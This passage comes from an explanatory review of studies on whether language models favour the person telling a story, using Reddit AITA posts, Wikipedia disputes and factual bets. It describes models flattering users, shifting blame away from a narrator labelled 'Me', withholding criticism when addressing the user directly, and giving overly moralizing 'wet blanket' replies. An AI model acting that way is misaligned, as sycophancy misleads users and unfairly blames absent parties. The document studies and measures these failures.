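Through the API, three of the four models scored far below the 48% average of the older models that Cheng and colleagues tested. In the apps, their rates roughly doubled. Randomness does not explain the difference. The researchers asked each question in three separate app conversations, and in 91.4% of cases all three runs agreed on whether the model had cleared both narrators.

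Greater leniency in the apps would be enough to explain the rise, since general leniency can raise any double-clearance rate. If ChatGPT cleared every narrator with the same probability, and each verdict were independent, raising that probability from about 45% to about 67% would raise its double-clearance rate from 20.4% to 44.6%. The app may therefore favour narrators more than the API does, or it may be more lenient with everyone.

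Klem and Peters suggest that the apps' instructions encourage warmth, which then affects the verdict, although their design cannot test this. Isley and colleagues provide some evidence that it could happen. They told two models to be more receptive (more willing to acknowledge the user's view) and compared verdicts on first-person and third-person versions of 200 posts. On their scale, 0.5 means no net change. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives the share of verdicts that moved in the user's favour minus the share that moved against. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 went from −6 points to +12, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from −2 to +8.

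The order of the steps mattered. When the models first wrote their usual reply and then revised its tone while keeping the judgment, the results were −4 points for Claude and 0 for Gemini, and the replies still became much more receptive. An app could therefore be kind to Paul without changing its verdict on him, as long as it settled the verdict first.

DeepSeek's score moved the other way, falling from 82.3% through the API to 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters write that the app "appeared more principled" and suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may favour consistent judgments. This explanation is weak because the same company provides both the API and the app. The lower score may not reflect principle either. The study reports only how often the models cleared both narrators, so the app could have scored lower by blaming both more often.

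Training a model to be consistent in one respect does not necessarily make it consistent in another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model by having it reward its own moral arguments. Before training, reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's choice in 14.3% of pairs, compared with 6.6% afterward. Its double-clearance rate on ELEPHANT fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%.

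Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt worked better, without any training. Reversing the options then changed the choice in only 2.1% of pairs, and the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators fell to 26.8%. With arbitrary examples, reversing the options changed the choice in only 4.3% of pairs, but the model cleared both narrators in 48.8%. The paper concludes that the trained model sides with whichever person is narrating, though, as with the apps, it might instead tend to avoid blaming either person. The results do show that consistent answers when the options are reordered are poor evidence that a model's verdict will stay the same when the other party tells the story.

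Developers' own reports use broader measures. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that sycophancy improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, increased slightly. Both changes matter because a model can almost stop siding with both narrators and start rejecting both instead, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in Mazur's benchmark show. A perspective swap would show whether the harsher tone extends to Sonnet 5's verdicts.

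Anthropic has also examined how Claude gives personal guidance in real conversations. One common problem was that Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. An automatic classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and held its position when challenged. The classifier had no account from the absent partner or friend, so the 25% does not measure how often Claude would have taken that person's side had they asked instead.

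## Changing only a name or a pronoun

Letting each party narrate means writing the story twice, and the two versions usually differ in more than who says "I". Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026), in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, avoided this by taking existing arguments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss their work, and replacing one speaker's username with "Me". They left the comments themselves unchanged.

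The arguments came from Conversations Gone Awry, a collection in which three crowdworkers had checked each comment for personal attacks. Farzi and colleagues kept only the conversations with a single attack, which always came in the last comment. Half of these had three speakers or fewer, and the largest had nine. In one conversation, Joshuaingram asks Jros83 to explain some apparently impolite messages. Jros83 claims to be an impartial observer, and Joshuaingram tells Jros83 not to "come around saying stupid shit".

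Each conversation had a neutral version with usernames throughout, plus one version per speaker in which "Me" replaced that speaker's username. For each version, the models answered whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made a personal attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. The last question has no official answer, so Farzi and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it named the attacker.

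They also asked each question with the final comment hidden. This is an odd test, because the model has to name the author of an attack it can't see. But the comment is hidden in every version, so a change in the answers still shows the effect of "Me".

### How much blame moved

The table gives the combined results for four models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and gpt-4.1-mini:

| Answer | Final attack | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Change |
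|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker behaved worse | Visible | 66.7% | 58.5% | −8.2 points |
| Attacker behaved worse | Hidden | 48.2% | 38.3% | −9.9 points |
| Attacker made the attack | Visible | 78.5% | 72.0% | −6.5 points |
| Attacker made the attack | Hidden | 46.3% | 40.0% | −6.3 points |
| There was an attack | Visible | 75.8% | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| There was an attack | Hidden | 29.7% | 29.9% | +0.2 points |

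The models identified the attack about as often as before, but blamed "Me" for it less often. Farzi and colleagues found that even in the conversations where a model had identified the visible attack, blame on the attacker fell from 67.7% to 57.7%. General leniency can't explain this, because the models had to blame somebody.

With the attack visible, blame on the attacker was 58.5% when the attacker was "Me" and 70.5% when another speaker was, a narrator gap of 12.0 points. Compared with the neutral version, labeling the attacker "Me" lowered blame by 8.2 points, and labeling someone else "Me" raised it by 3.8. With the attack hidden, the gap grew to 16.5 points, so the label mattered more when the models had less evidence.

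Farzi and colleagues also report a "corruption rate", the share of correct neutral verdicts that became wrong when the attacker was "Me". On the question of whose behaviour was worse, the rate was 26.8% with the attack visible and 40.6% with it hidden. These figures are much larger than the drop of eight or ten points because they ignore verdicts that changed from wrong to right. With the attack visible, the models lost about 18 points (26.8% of 66.7%) from verdicts that became wrong, but must have gained about 10 from verdicts that became right.

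Some of the losses are noise. When the attack was hidden, 17.1% of the correct "yes" answers to the first question also disappeared, although the overall share of "yes" answers hardly changed. The models answered with some randomness, and Farzi and colleagues don't report a second run of the neutral version, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance. The net changes in the table are therefore the better measure of bias.

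### Two models with a large gap and two with a small one

The averages hide a sharp split between the models. This table shows how often each one blamed the attacker when the attack was visible:

| Model | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" | Narrator gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 42.8% | 72.9% | 30.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 45.2% | 73.6% | 28.4 points |
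| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 5.0 points |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 77.9% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 1.0 point |

The plain average of these gaps is 16 points, so the combined figure of 12 must weight the models unequally.

Llama's verdict depended heavily on the label. With the attack hidden, it blamed an attacker called "Me" 24.9% of the time, below the 36.1% expected from random guessing. With the attack visible, its accuracy at identifying who made the attack fell from 76.2% to 52.1%. The text contained the answer, so Llama was making factual errors as well as judging leniently.

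By contrast, gpt-4.1-mini's verdicts barely changed. It blamed an attacker called "Me" 2.1 points less often with the attack visible and 1.0 point less often with it hidden, and it became slightly better at identifying the attacker. It also blamed an innocent "Me" in 13.8% of cases with the attack visible and 25.1% with it hidden. Farzi and colleagues treat this as a drawback of its tendency to blame the narrator, but they don't report how often it blamed the same innocent people under their usernames, so the accusations could be ordinary mistakes.

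Three of the four models are small open models from 2024. The fourth, from 2025, has also been superseded, and it has the smallest gap. That fits the near-zero effects Isley and colleagues found in recent models, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### When avoiding "Me" looks like good judgment

Naming an innocent speaker "Me" seemed to make the models better at finding the attacker. When the attack was visible, their accuracy rose by 13.1 points in two-person conversations but fell by 0.7 points in six-person conversations. When the attack was hidden, it rose by 16.2 points with two people and by 1.1 points with six.

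Farzi and colleagues attribute the gain to elimination. If a model avoids blaming "Me" and there are only two speakers, it has to name the other one, who happens to be the attacker. With six speakers, a model that avoids "Me" still has five others to choose from.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the advantage should shrink. Someone guessing among *n* speakers is right with probability 1/*n*. Ruling out one innocent speaker raises this to 1/(*n* − 1), so the gain is:

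1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n* = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1))

A model that guessed but always ruled out "Me" would gain 50 points with two speakers and 3.3 with six. If it ruled out "Me" just under a third of the time, it would gain 16.2 points with two speakers and 1.1 with six, which are the actual gains with the attack hidden. The match is closer than expected from such a crude calculation, since the real models did better than guessing, but it supports the explanation.

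Farzi and colleagues call the effect of "Me" asymmetric because it harms verdicts on guilty narrators but does little to improve verdicts on innocent ones. A single reluctance to name "Me" as the attacker would produce both results. It would make the right answer less likely whenever "Me" is the attacker, however many speakers there are, but would help when "Me" is innocent only if there are few other suspects.

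This could mislead anyone checking a model used to handle complaints. If all the test complaints came from innocent people in two-person disputes, a model biased towards the narrator would appear more accurate than an unbiased one.

### Who is "Me"?

The prompts don't define the label "Me". A model might take "Me" to be the user, as in a chat log copied from the user's phone. It might also take "Me" to be itself, since answering "Me" when asked who behaved badly is literally a confession. Or it might treat "Me" as an odd username. The result is evidence of bias towards the user only if the model takes "Me" to be the user.

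Two studies make the second reading more plausible. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate selections of story elements on a seven-point scale. Models rated their own selections 4.92 on average when these were labelled "your own selection" and 4.50 when they were labelled as another language model's. The difference was almost the same for selections that other models had actually made. Rating story elements is very different from assigning blame, but *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 4 also shifted blame to the other party when told to imagine being one side of a dilemma.

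The scoring method might also have exaggerated the effect. It matched each reply to the listed options, one of which was "Me". A chatbot blaming its user would more naturally answer "You", which was not on the list. If some replies used "You", the method would have missed correct verdicts on attackers called "Me".

A few extra prompts could settle the question. They would keep the usernames and add one line above the conversation: "I am Joshuaingram", "You are Joshuaingram" or "Joshuaingram is a friend of mine". If the models favour the user, the first line should reduce blame on Joshuaingram the most. If they favour themselves, the second should. If none of the lines affects blame but "Me" still does, the label itself is probably responsible. Replacing the username with a meaningless label such as "Speaker 4" would test that.

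*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design without this ambiguity. It presents 60 two-sided disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak. The versions of each dispute differ only in the order of the two positions and in which side is described as the user's own. This makes it possible to compare the model's support for a position when it is "my" view and when it is "their" view. However, these disputes are mostly about whose opinion is better, whereas the Wikipedia quarrels are about how people behaved.

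### "I" without a user behind it

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, come close to testing whether the word "I" is enough to win a model's favour, even when the speaker is plainly not the user. They took 550 first-person sentences, half fair and half unfair, and wrote 26 variants of each with other pronouns, names and gender markers. One fair example is "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." In an unfair one, a child deserves a pet because the child is not responsible.

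Nine models labelled each sentence fair or unfair. The prompt called the model a "sentence fairness classifier" and presented the text as a sentence to classify, so little in it suggested that the "I" was the user.

Most of the models approved of third-person sentences most often, then first-person ones, then second-person ones. Compared with first-person sentences, Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine, called third-person sentences fair 5.3 points more often and second-person sentences fair 7.0 points less often. The higher approval of third-person sentences is the opposite of what a preference for "I" would produce. Despite the difference in approval, Grok's accuracy was almost the same in the first person (77.1%) and the third (76.8%).

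The pronoun may not account for all of the 5.3 points. Each average combines variants with different gender markers, and those markers affected the verdicts more than the pronouns did. Grok called sentences about non-binary people fair 24.2 points more often than sentences about men or women. Changing "I" to "he" or "she" also reveals a gender. And most of the sentences claim that someone deserves something, without describing a conflict or giving a second person's account.

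Fernandes and colleagues suggest that "you" did badly because it often appears in warnings and confrontations in the models' training data, but they didn't test this. In these sentences "you" referred to nobody in particular, so the result doesn't show a bias against users.

### Betting against a friend

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* makes the user's stake explicit by presenting factual bets between the user and a friend. It uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question has four prompts, and the user is right in two of them and speaks first in two.

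An unbiased model may make mistakes, but it should make them equally often for both people. The percentage of bets that users win when they are right and the percentage they win when they are wrong should therefore add up to 100. Anything above or below that is the narrator gap:

| Model | User wins when right | User wins when wrong | Narrator gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 18.2% | +12 points |
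| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 21.2% | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 6.0% | −9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82.8% | 3.4% | −14 points |

Claude almost never wrongly ruled in the user's favour, but it wrongly ruled against the user about 17% of the time. GPT-4o made both kinds of mistake, more often in the user's favour.

Claude and Mistral no longer tended to side against the user when the researchers removed the bet and asked only "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" The paper calls the earlier pattern "moral remorse" and speculates that training for fairness makes these models overcorrect when siding with the user would hurt someone else. But hurting someone else doesn't reliably turn a model against the narrator, since Llama and Qwen readily blamed the other speaker in a Wikipedia quarrel, which also hurts that person.

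The order of the claims mattered nearly as much as who made them. When the user was right, Gemini picked the user 89% of the time if the user's claim came first and 99% if it came second. The four prompts balance out this order effect. In Farzi and colleagues' printed examples, however, "Me" is the last option in both versions that contain it. If their models also favoured the last option, the models would have blamed "Me" more often, and the true bias towards narrators would be larger than the reported one.

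The significance tests for the wager results also overstate the evidence, because they treat every answer as independent. Each model gave 20,000 answers, but these were 50 repetitions of 400 prompts with randomness set to its minimum, so the repetitions add little new information. GPT-4o's fairly small gap could depend on a handful of questions.

### Taking the narrator's word for it

A model can also favour a narrator by failing to notice that the story makes no sense. *Common Sense vs. Morality* (Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoMoral, a test made of 802 short moral dilemmas that each contain something impossible, such as moonlight on the night of a new moon. The impossibility concerns the narrator in 475 dilemmas and another character in the other 327. The model is asked only about the dilemma, so it has to notice the impossibility without being prompted.

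All ten models pointed out the problem less often when it concerned the narrator. Llama-3.1-8B pointed it out in 22.0% of stories about the narrator and 30.1% of stories about someone else. For Gemma 4B, the figures were 6.1% and 17.5%.

Asking the models to look for contradictions helped a lot, but it didn't remove the difference. Llama's rates rose to 83.1% and 86.8%. Purkayastha and colleagues write that the gap narrowed somewhat. It did in the Llama models, but it widened in all four Qwen models, and the average gap across the ten models grew from 5.1 points to 7.0. Telling a chatbot to check a user's story might therefore make it more sceptical of everyone, but still less sceptical of the user than of other people.

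The two groups of stories are not matched pairs, which weakens the comparison. For example, a bearded kindergartner may be easier to spot as somebody's friend than as the narrator. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Qwen 7B's overall rate without the instruction is 13.5%, which is higher than its rate for either group, but an overall rate can't be higher than both of the rates it averages. All ten models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

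Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that models treat narrators as authoritative because narrators in their training texts rarely contradict themselves. If so, a model might accept Paul's stated intention as readily as it accepts the moonlight. But models don't always accept what people say about themselves. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that models may fail to acknowledge that a user holds a belief when the belief is false.

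### What happens inside the model

*When Truth Is Overridden* provides the clearest sign that first-person wording helps the speaker. On its factual questions, first-person wording raised agreement with a wrong answer by an average of 13.6% over third-person wording in seven small open models. The "I" in these questions is the user, unlike the "I" in Fernandes and colleagues' sentences, which may be why the two studies had opposite results. The tasks also differ, so the comparison can't establish that this is the reason.

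The researchers then looked for the difference inside Llama-3.1-8B. The model processes text in a series of layers, and after each one the researchers estimated which answer it would give if it stopped there. Up to about layer 24 of 32, first-person and third-person opinions had almost no effect on these estimates. In later layers, both moved the estimates away from those for the same question without an opinion, and first-person opinions moved them further. The model's internal states also differed clearly by grammatical person, but hardly at all by whether the speaker claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

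To test whether the late layers cause the agreement, the researchers copied the model's internal state from a run without an opinion into a run with one. Llama's agreement with the wrong answer dropped by 36%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, where replacing the internal state is close to replacing the answer itself. They also compared an opinion with no opinion, rather than "I" with "they", so the experiment doesn't explain the effect of the pronoun. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes a related criticism, that earlier research had not identified the individual components that carry a stated opinion.

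It is also unclear whether the same process affects moral verdicts. In these experiments, the user's opinion conflicts with a fact that the model would often have recalled correctly otherwise. A model judging Paul has no stored answer about whether he was wrong to call his mother, so telling his story in the first person may not override anything comparable.

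## Reddit posts rewritten in another voice or with self-defence added

The narrator's voice might matter more or less in a real quarrel than in a factual question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested its effect on verdicts about quarrels in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026). They took 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025 and had a language model edit each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded, then gave about 129,000 verdicts on the edited posts.

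The table shows how often each edit changed the verdict that the same model had given on the original:

| Edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a background sentence | The narrator's height and weight | 7.9% |
| Change a trivial detail | A conversation now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was warm for the season | 8.1% |
| Plain first person | "Am I at fault" replaces "AITA" | 21.3% |
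| Third person | "The main person" replaces "I" | 27.3% |
| Narrator admits guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Narrator reports disapproval | Most people say the narrator overreacted | 11.6% |
| Narrator admits a habit | This isn't the first time | 12.1% |
| Narrator claims innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Narrator reports approval | Everyone says the narrator did the right thing | 9.1% |
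| Narrator accuses the other party of a habit | This is how she always acts | 10.6% |

Any move between the five AITA verdicts counts as a change, even one from NTA to NAH, where the narrator is still cleared and only the verdict on the other party changes.

### How often verdicts change without any edit

Models sometimes change their verdict when they read exactly the same post again. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the unedited posts three times and counted how often the three verdicts were not all the same:

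| Model | Three identical runs disagreed | Trivial edits | Change of voice | Added sentence about blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than the models' own inconsistency, but such edits probably have a small effect of their own, most clearly in GPT-4.1. The 8.3% figure for inconsistency comes from three runs, which have more chances to disagree than two. When three verdicts split two to one, a randomly chosen pair differs two-thirds of the time, so a single rerun would change only about 5.5% of verdicts. Changing the voice has a much larger effect than inconsistency by either measure.

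Edits changed verdicts more often on posts that the model judged inconsistently. For posts that the models judged 15 times, the researchers kept the first verdict for comparison and used the other 14 to measure how much the verdicts varied. The more they varied, the more likely an edit was to change the verdict, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Across all the edits, NAH verdicts changed 54.0% of the time, ESH 50.6%, YTA 29.8% and NTA 8.9%.

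### Which way the blame moved

When posts were rewritten out of the first person, the models gave fewer verdicts that blamed one party (YTA and NTA) and more that blamed everyone (ESH) or no one (NAH). If first-person narration had biased the models in the narrator's favour, the change should instead have turned many NTA verdicts into YTA.

A changed verdict can help or hurt the narrator. For example, a change from NTA to ESH blames the narrator, and one from YTA to NAH removes the blame. Of the 5,640 verdict changes that followed a change of voice, 1,852 blamed a narrator whom the model had cleared, and 1,254 cleared a narrator whom it had blamed. The rest didn't affect whether the narrator was blamed. This is a net increase of 598 blamed narrators in roughly 23,500 verdicts, or about 2.5 percentage points.

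The original posts got slightly kinder verdicts than the rewritten ones, a difference of 2.5 points. This is weak evidence that the models favoured the person speaking, because the published counts combine the third-person rewrites with the first-person ones, which are still written with "I".

The 24.3% figure conflicts less than it seems to with the near-zero effect that Isley and colleagues found. Their score lets changes in opposite directions cancel out, and it treats YTA and ESH as the same verdict if both fault the poster. A model could therefore change its label on a quarter of posts and still score close to 0.5.

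Across all 11 edits, 72% of GPT-4.1's verdict changes left the narrator's status the same, while 78% of Qwen's reversed it. An edit to Paul's post would have been less likely to reverse his status if he had asked GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 changed its label more often than Qwen when an edit added a sentence about blame.

### The question changed along with the voice

The rewrites that changed a post's voice also removed mentions of the forum. For an ordinary AITA post, the model was told that the text came from "Am I the Asshole" and asked whether the poster was "the asshole". The first-person rewrites dropped all references to Reddit and ended with a general question such as "Am I at fault?" The model chose between labels such as "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong". The third-person rewrites used different labels, about whether "the main person" was at fault.

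These labels differ in meaning, which may explain some of the changes in verdict. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole, so the plainer wording could make it easier to blame the narrator, the other party or both. NTA also means that the other party is to blame, while one version of the first-person labels means only that the narrator is not in the wrong.

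The first-person rewrite removes the forum's language but keeps the "I", so it shows how often verdicts change when the narrator's perspective stays the same. It changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. Only the six-point difference could be due to removing "I", and even that has other possible causes. In one third-person rewrite, "he gave me his old gaming chair" became a sentence about "their partner" giving a chair to "the main person", which also removed the ex-boyfriend's gender and made the story sound like a case file.

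A further experiment changed only the instructions. The main prompt had asked for the label first and an explanation second. Reversing that order changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a message that the developer sends ahead of the user's, changed 22.5%. These rates come from a smaller, stratified sample with fewer of the stable NTA verdicts, so they are probably higher than they would have been for all the posts. Still, the order and placement of the instructions can change many verdicts even when the narrator stays the same.

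Extra reasoning improved consistency across prompt formats only slightly. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three labelled formats for 69.2% of texts when it reasoned at length and 67.8% when it didn't. The figures were 61.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 58.6% for DeepSeek-V3. This counts against Wang's suggestion that R1's reasoning made its moral verdicts more consistent, although these figures measure consistency between prompt formats, not between narrators.

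Two people checked a sample of 100 edits and agreed that all of them preserved the main conflict. One found unintended changes to the details in 19 edits and the other in 8, and their agreement on which edits had these changes was no better than chance.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that the models explained themselves more confidently after a change of voice, especially in the third person. They measured confidence by counting words such as "clearly" and subtracting words such as "perhaps". The third-person increase was 0.082 per 100 words, or about one word in 1,200, which is too small for a reader to notice. This count may also not measure confidence well. *What Did They Mean?* reports that replies to 33 of 36 first-person prompts and 30 of 36 third-person prompts acknowledged uncertainty but didn't reflect it in their conclusions.

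### When claiming innocence backfires

Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here", or a similar sentence, raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by an average of 1.9 percentage points across the four models. A model that simply went along with its user would have blamed the narrator less often. Adding a sentence that reported other people's disapproval raised the share by 4.3 points, the largest shift of any added sentence.

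The other attempts to help the narrator did little better. Together, the three kinds of edit meant to clear the narrator led to blame in 1,404 cases and removed it in 938. The three meant to incriminate the narrator led to blame in 1,931 cases and removed it in 601. Editing a post did not by itself make the models harsher, since trivial edits led to blame in 239 cases and removed it in 490 (calculated by subtracting the other groups from the published totals).

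One post shows how self-defence can go wrong. A man has often seen his girlfriend of three years suffer severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her to reconsider. She feels judged, and worries that she couldn't talk to him if she became anxious later. He asks whether he was the asshole for questioning her decision.

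Three of the four models found no one at fault in the original post, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. After an edit replaced the poster's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him alone. Claude called him "paternalistic" and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive", although the edit didn't change what he had done.

The verdict on this post was unusually easy to change. Four models each judged 11 edited versions, and 26 of the 44 verdicts differed from the original. In 24 of those 26, a model that had cleared him now blamed him. The claim of innocence can account for at most four of the changes, and almost any edit seems to have made him look worse.

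Some edits also removed self-doubt or remorse, because the editing model was instructed to delete any statement that contradicted the new one. In the tea post, the new sentence replaced a question that showed some self-doubt. In another post, the edit removed "I felt bad for blowing up" before adding the claim of innocence. Removing an expression of remorse may be enough to bring the narrator more blame. Adding the claim while leaving the question and the remorse in place would show whether the claim itself increases blame.

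Even if it does, the models' inference may be reasonable. People who are sure they did nothing wrong have less need to ask, and some who announce their innocence may be trying to head off criticism. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a narrator is at fault. If narrators who are at fault are just 1.1 times as likely to claim innocence as those who aren't, the claim should raise that chance to about 32%. Very weak evidence would therefore justify a shift of 1.9 points. The 4.3-point shift for other people's disapproval would need a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which seems modest if the narrator's friends have more information about the quarrel than the model does.

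People can also treat self-defence as a sign of guilt when it isn't one. *Anger Damns the Innocent*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports six studies of angry responses to accusations. Almost 5,000 online participants and 136 professionals, such as fraud investigators and auditors, took anger as a sign of guilt. But people were angrier when the accusation was false, so anger was actually a sign of innocence. A calm sentence in a Reddit post is a much milder form of self-defence, but the models' suspicion could be mistaken in the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had no record of what happened in the quarrels, so they couldn't check.

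### A claim of innocence is not a stated intention

"I don't think I did anything wrong" is the narrator's own verdict. "I wanted to spare her another anxious evening" states an intention, which gives a judge a motive to weigh. If true, it makes the boyfriend's question a clumsy attempt to help her rather than control her.

Kim and Crockett (2022), in *Narrating the "what" and "why" of our moral actions*, describe moral narratives as people's accounts of what they did and why, often told to defend or improve their reputation. A bare claim of innocence gives neither the action nor the explanation. *Goal inference in moral narratives* distinguishes a narrator's goal of conveying what happened from the goal of making a good impression, and a claim of innocence serves only the second goal.

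In the tea post, both versions include the boyfriend's worry about his girlfriend's anxiety, so the edit changed how he judged himself but not his stated intention. The harsher verdicts therefore don't show that the models ignored his motive or that they distrust stated intentions in general. A model could distrust Paul when he says he did nothing wrong and still believe him when he says he was worried about the rent.

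The backfire does not rule out narrator bias, because the other party never tells the story in this experiment. If the girlfriend had written the post and said that her boyfriend saw nothing wrong in what he did, the models might have blamed him even more.

### Free advice instead of a forced verdict

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel rarely give it five labels to choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also sent 100 original posts and 1,100 edited ones with no instructions, and used an automatic classifier to extract a verdict from each reply. The model blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdicts when it had to give a label first, and in 9.2% when it could reply freely.

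That 29-point drop could reflect leniency, where the model judges that the narrator did nothing wrong. It could also reflect tact, where the model still faults the narrator but too gently for the classifier to detect, or abstention, where the model gives advice without a judgment.

According to the published counts, the four models wrote about 4,800 free replies. The classifier labelled 775 of these (16%) as clearing a narrator whom the same model blamed when forced to choose a label, and 100 (2%) as doing the reverse. Clearing the narrator can therefore explain at most about 16 of the 29 points. The rest, at least about 13 points, must come from replies that blamed both parties or gave no verdict.

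The classifier found no verdict in 21.0% of free replies to the original posts, but it probably missed some. In a check on 59 replies, it found no verdict in 40%, while human raters found none in 15% to 19%. It seems to have misread hedged criticism. Isley and colleagues print one such reply, from Llama 4 Scout to someone who snapped at a charity collector: "you might have been a bit too mean". A person can see that this is a soft verdict. The classifier was much better at the simpler task of detecting whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the 16% is more reliable than the 21.0%.

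Even careful readers can find it hard to tell whether two replies differ in tone or in substance. In another of Isley and colleagues' cases, a pupil asks a friend to pay for a phone that broke when the friend tackled the pupil during a game. The model answered YTA to the first-person post. In reply to the third-person version, it wrote that the pupil had acted "not wrongly in a moral sense", but that the friend shouldn't have to pay. The automatic judge counted these as the same verdict, though counting labels would have recorded a change. Isley and colleagues present the case as one that readers could dispute.

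Some verdicts shifted in the narrator's favour even when the models still had to choose a label. When they explained first, or received the instructions in the system prompt, they cleared 940 narrators whom they had blamed in the label-first format, and blamed 295 whom they had cleared. Neither change encourages a model to comfort anyone. The label-first format may simply be harsh, perhaps because choosing a label immediately leaves less room to consider what can be said for the narrator. The 38.2% is therefore a doubtful baseline for the models' underlying moral judgments.

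*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* avoids this problem because the models replied freely both times. They dropped many of their critical verdicts when they addressed the user. However, the scoring for AITA posts recorded only whether a reply implied that the user had acted wrongly, so a reply that avoided the subject would count as clearing the user.

In one printed example, a juror boasts that he hid knowing the defendant from college and pushed the jury towards a conviction. When asked to evaluate the narrator, the model calls this highly unethical and potentially illegal. When it answers the juror directly, it suggests that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial and adds that jurors should be impartial. The direct answer still contains criticism, but the juror could easily miss it.

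The same study also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, and this time the scoring included an option for taking no stance. Models that had disagreed with an opinion when evaluating it independently almost never endorsed it when replying to the user. More often they found some merit in it or avoided giving a view. GPT-5 took no stance on 17.6% of the opinions it had disagreed with and 23.5% of those it had partly agreed with.

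Telling the models about the user's mood strengthened this tendency, even though the post stayed the same. When the system prompt said that the user had been lonely, the share of critical AITA verdicts that disappeared rose by a further 12.9 points on average. Distress added 10.3 points and joy 7.8, so much of the effect came from mentioning any emotion rather than from signs of vulnerability. On the opinion posts, telling GPT-4o that the user had been angry raised the rate at which it switched from disagreeing to taking no stance by 63.2 points.

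Together these results suggest that models giving open-ended advice avoid assigning blame at least as often as they withdraw it. The difference may matter little to the user, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If Paul asks whether he was wrong and gets only tips on talking to his sister, he may conclude that he wasn't. Tact is easier to defend than leaving the blame out. Isley and colleagues had participants compare human comments with gentler rewrites that still said the poster was wrong, and participants thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrites.

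The user was always the one whose conduct was in question, so none of this measures a narrator gap. A model might be just as reluctant to criticise Paul when Marta asks about him as when Paul asks about himself.

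## One-sided accounts told over several turns

Most of the experiments so far gave the model the whole conflict in one message. In a real chat, Paul might first say that his sister has stopped answering his calls, then that she lost her job, and only much later that she had asked him to keep the job loss secret. The model replies at each step without the later details, and each reply becomes part of its input for the next one.

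### Discussing a quarrel or only reading about it

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested whether talking with the poster changes a model's verdict. It used 100 AITA posts that readers had labelled YTA or NTA, each split into segments that told the story in order. In the passive condition, the model received the segments one at a time, with neutral acknowledgments in between. In the active condition, a second language model played the poster and turned each segment into a chat message, and the model under test replied as an adviser. The simulated poster was neutral, conceding (blaming themselves) or defending (airing grievances and justifying what they did).

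As the story unfolded, the researchers repeatedly asked the model whether the poster was at fault and recorded the probability it gave each answer. These probabilities can reveal shifts too small to change the model's answer.

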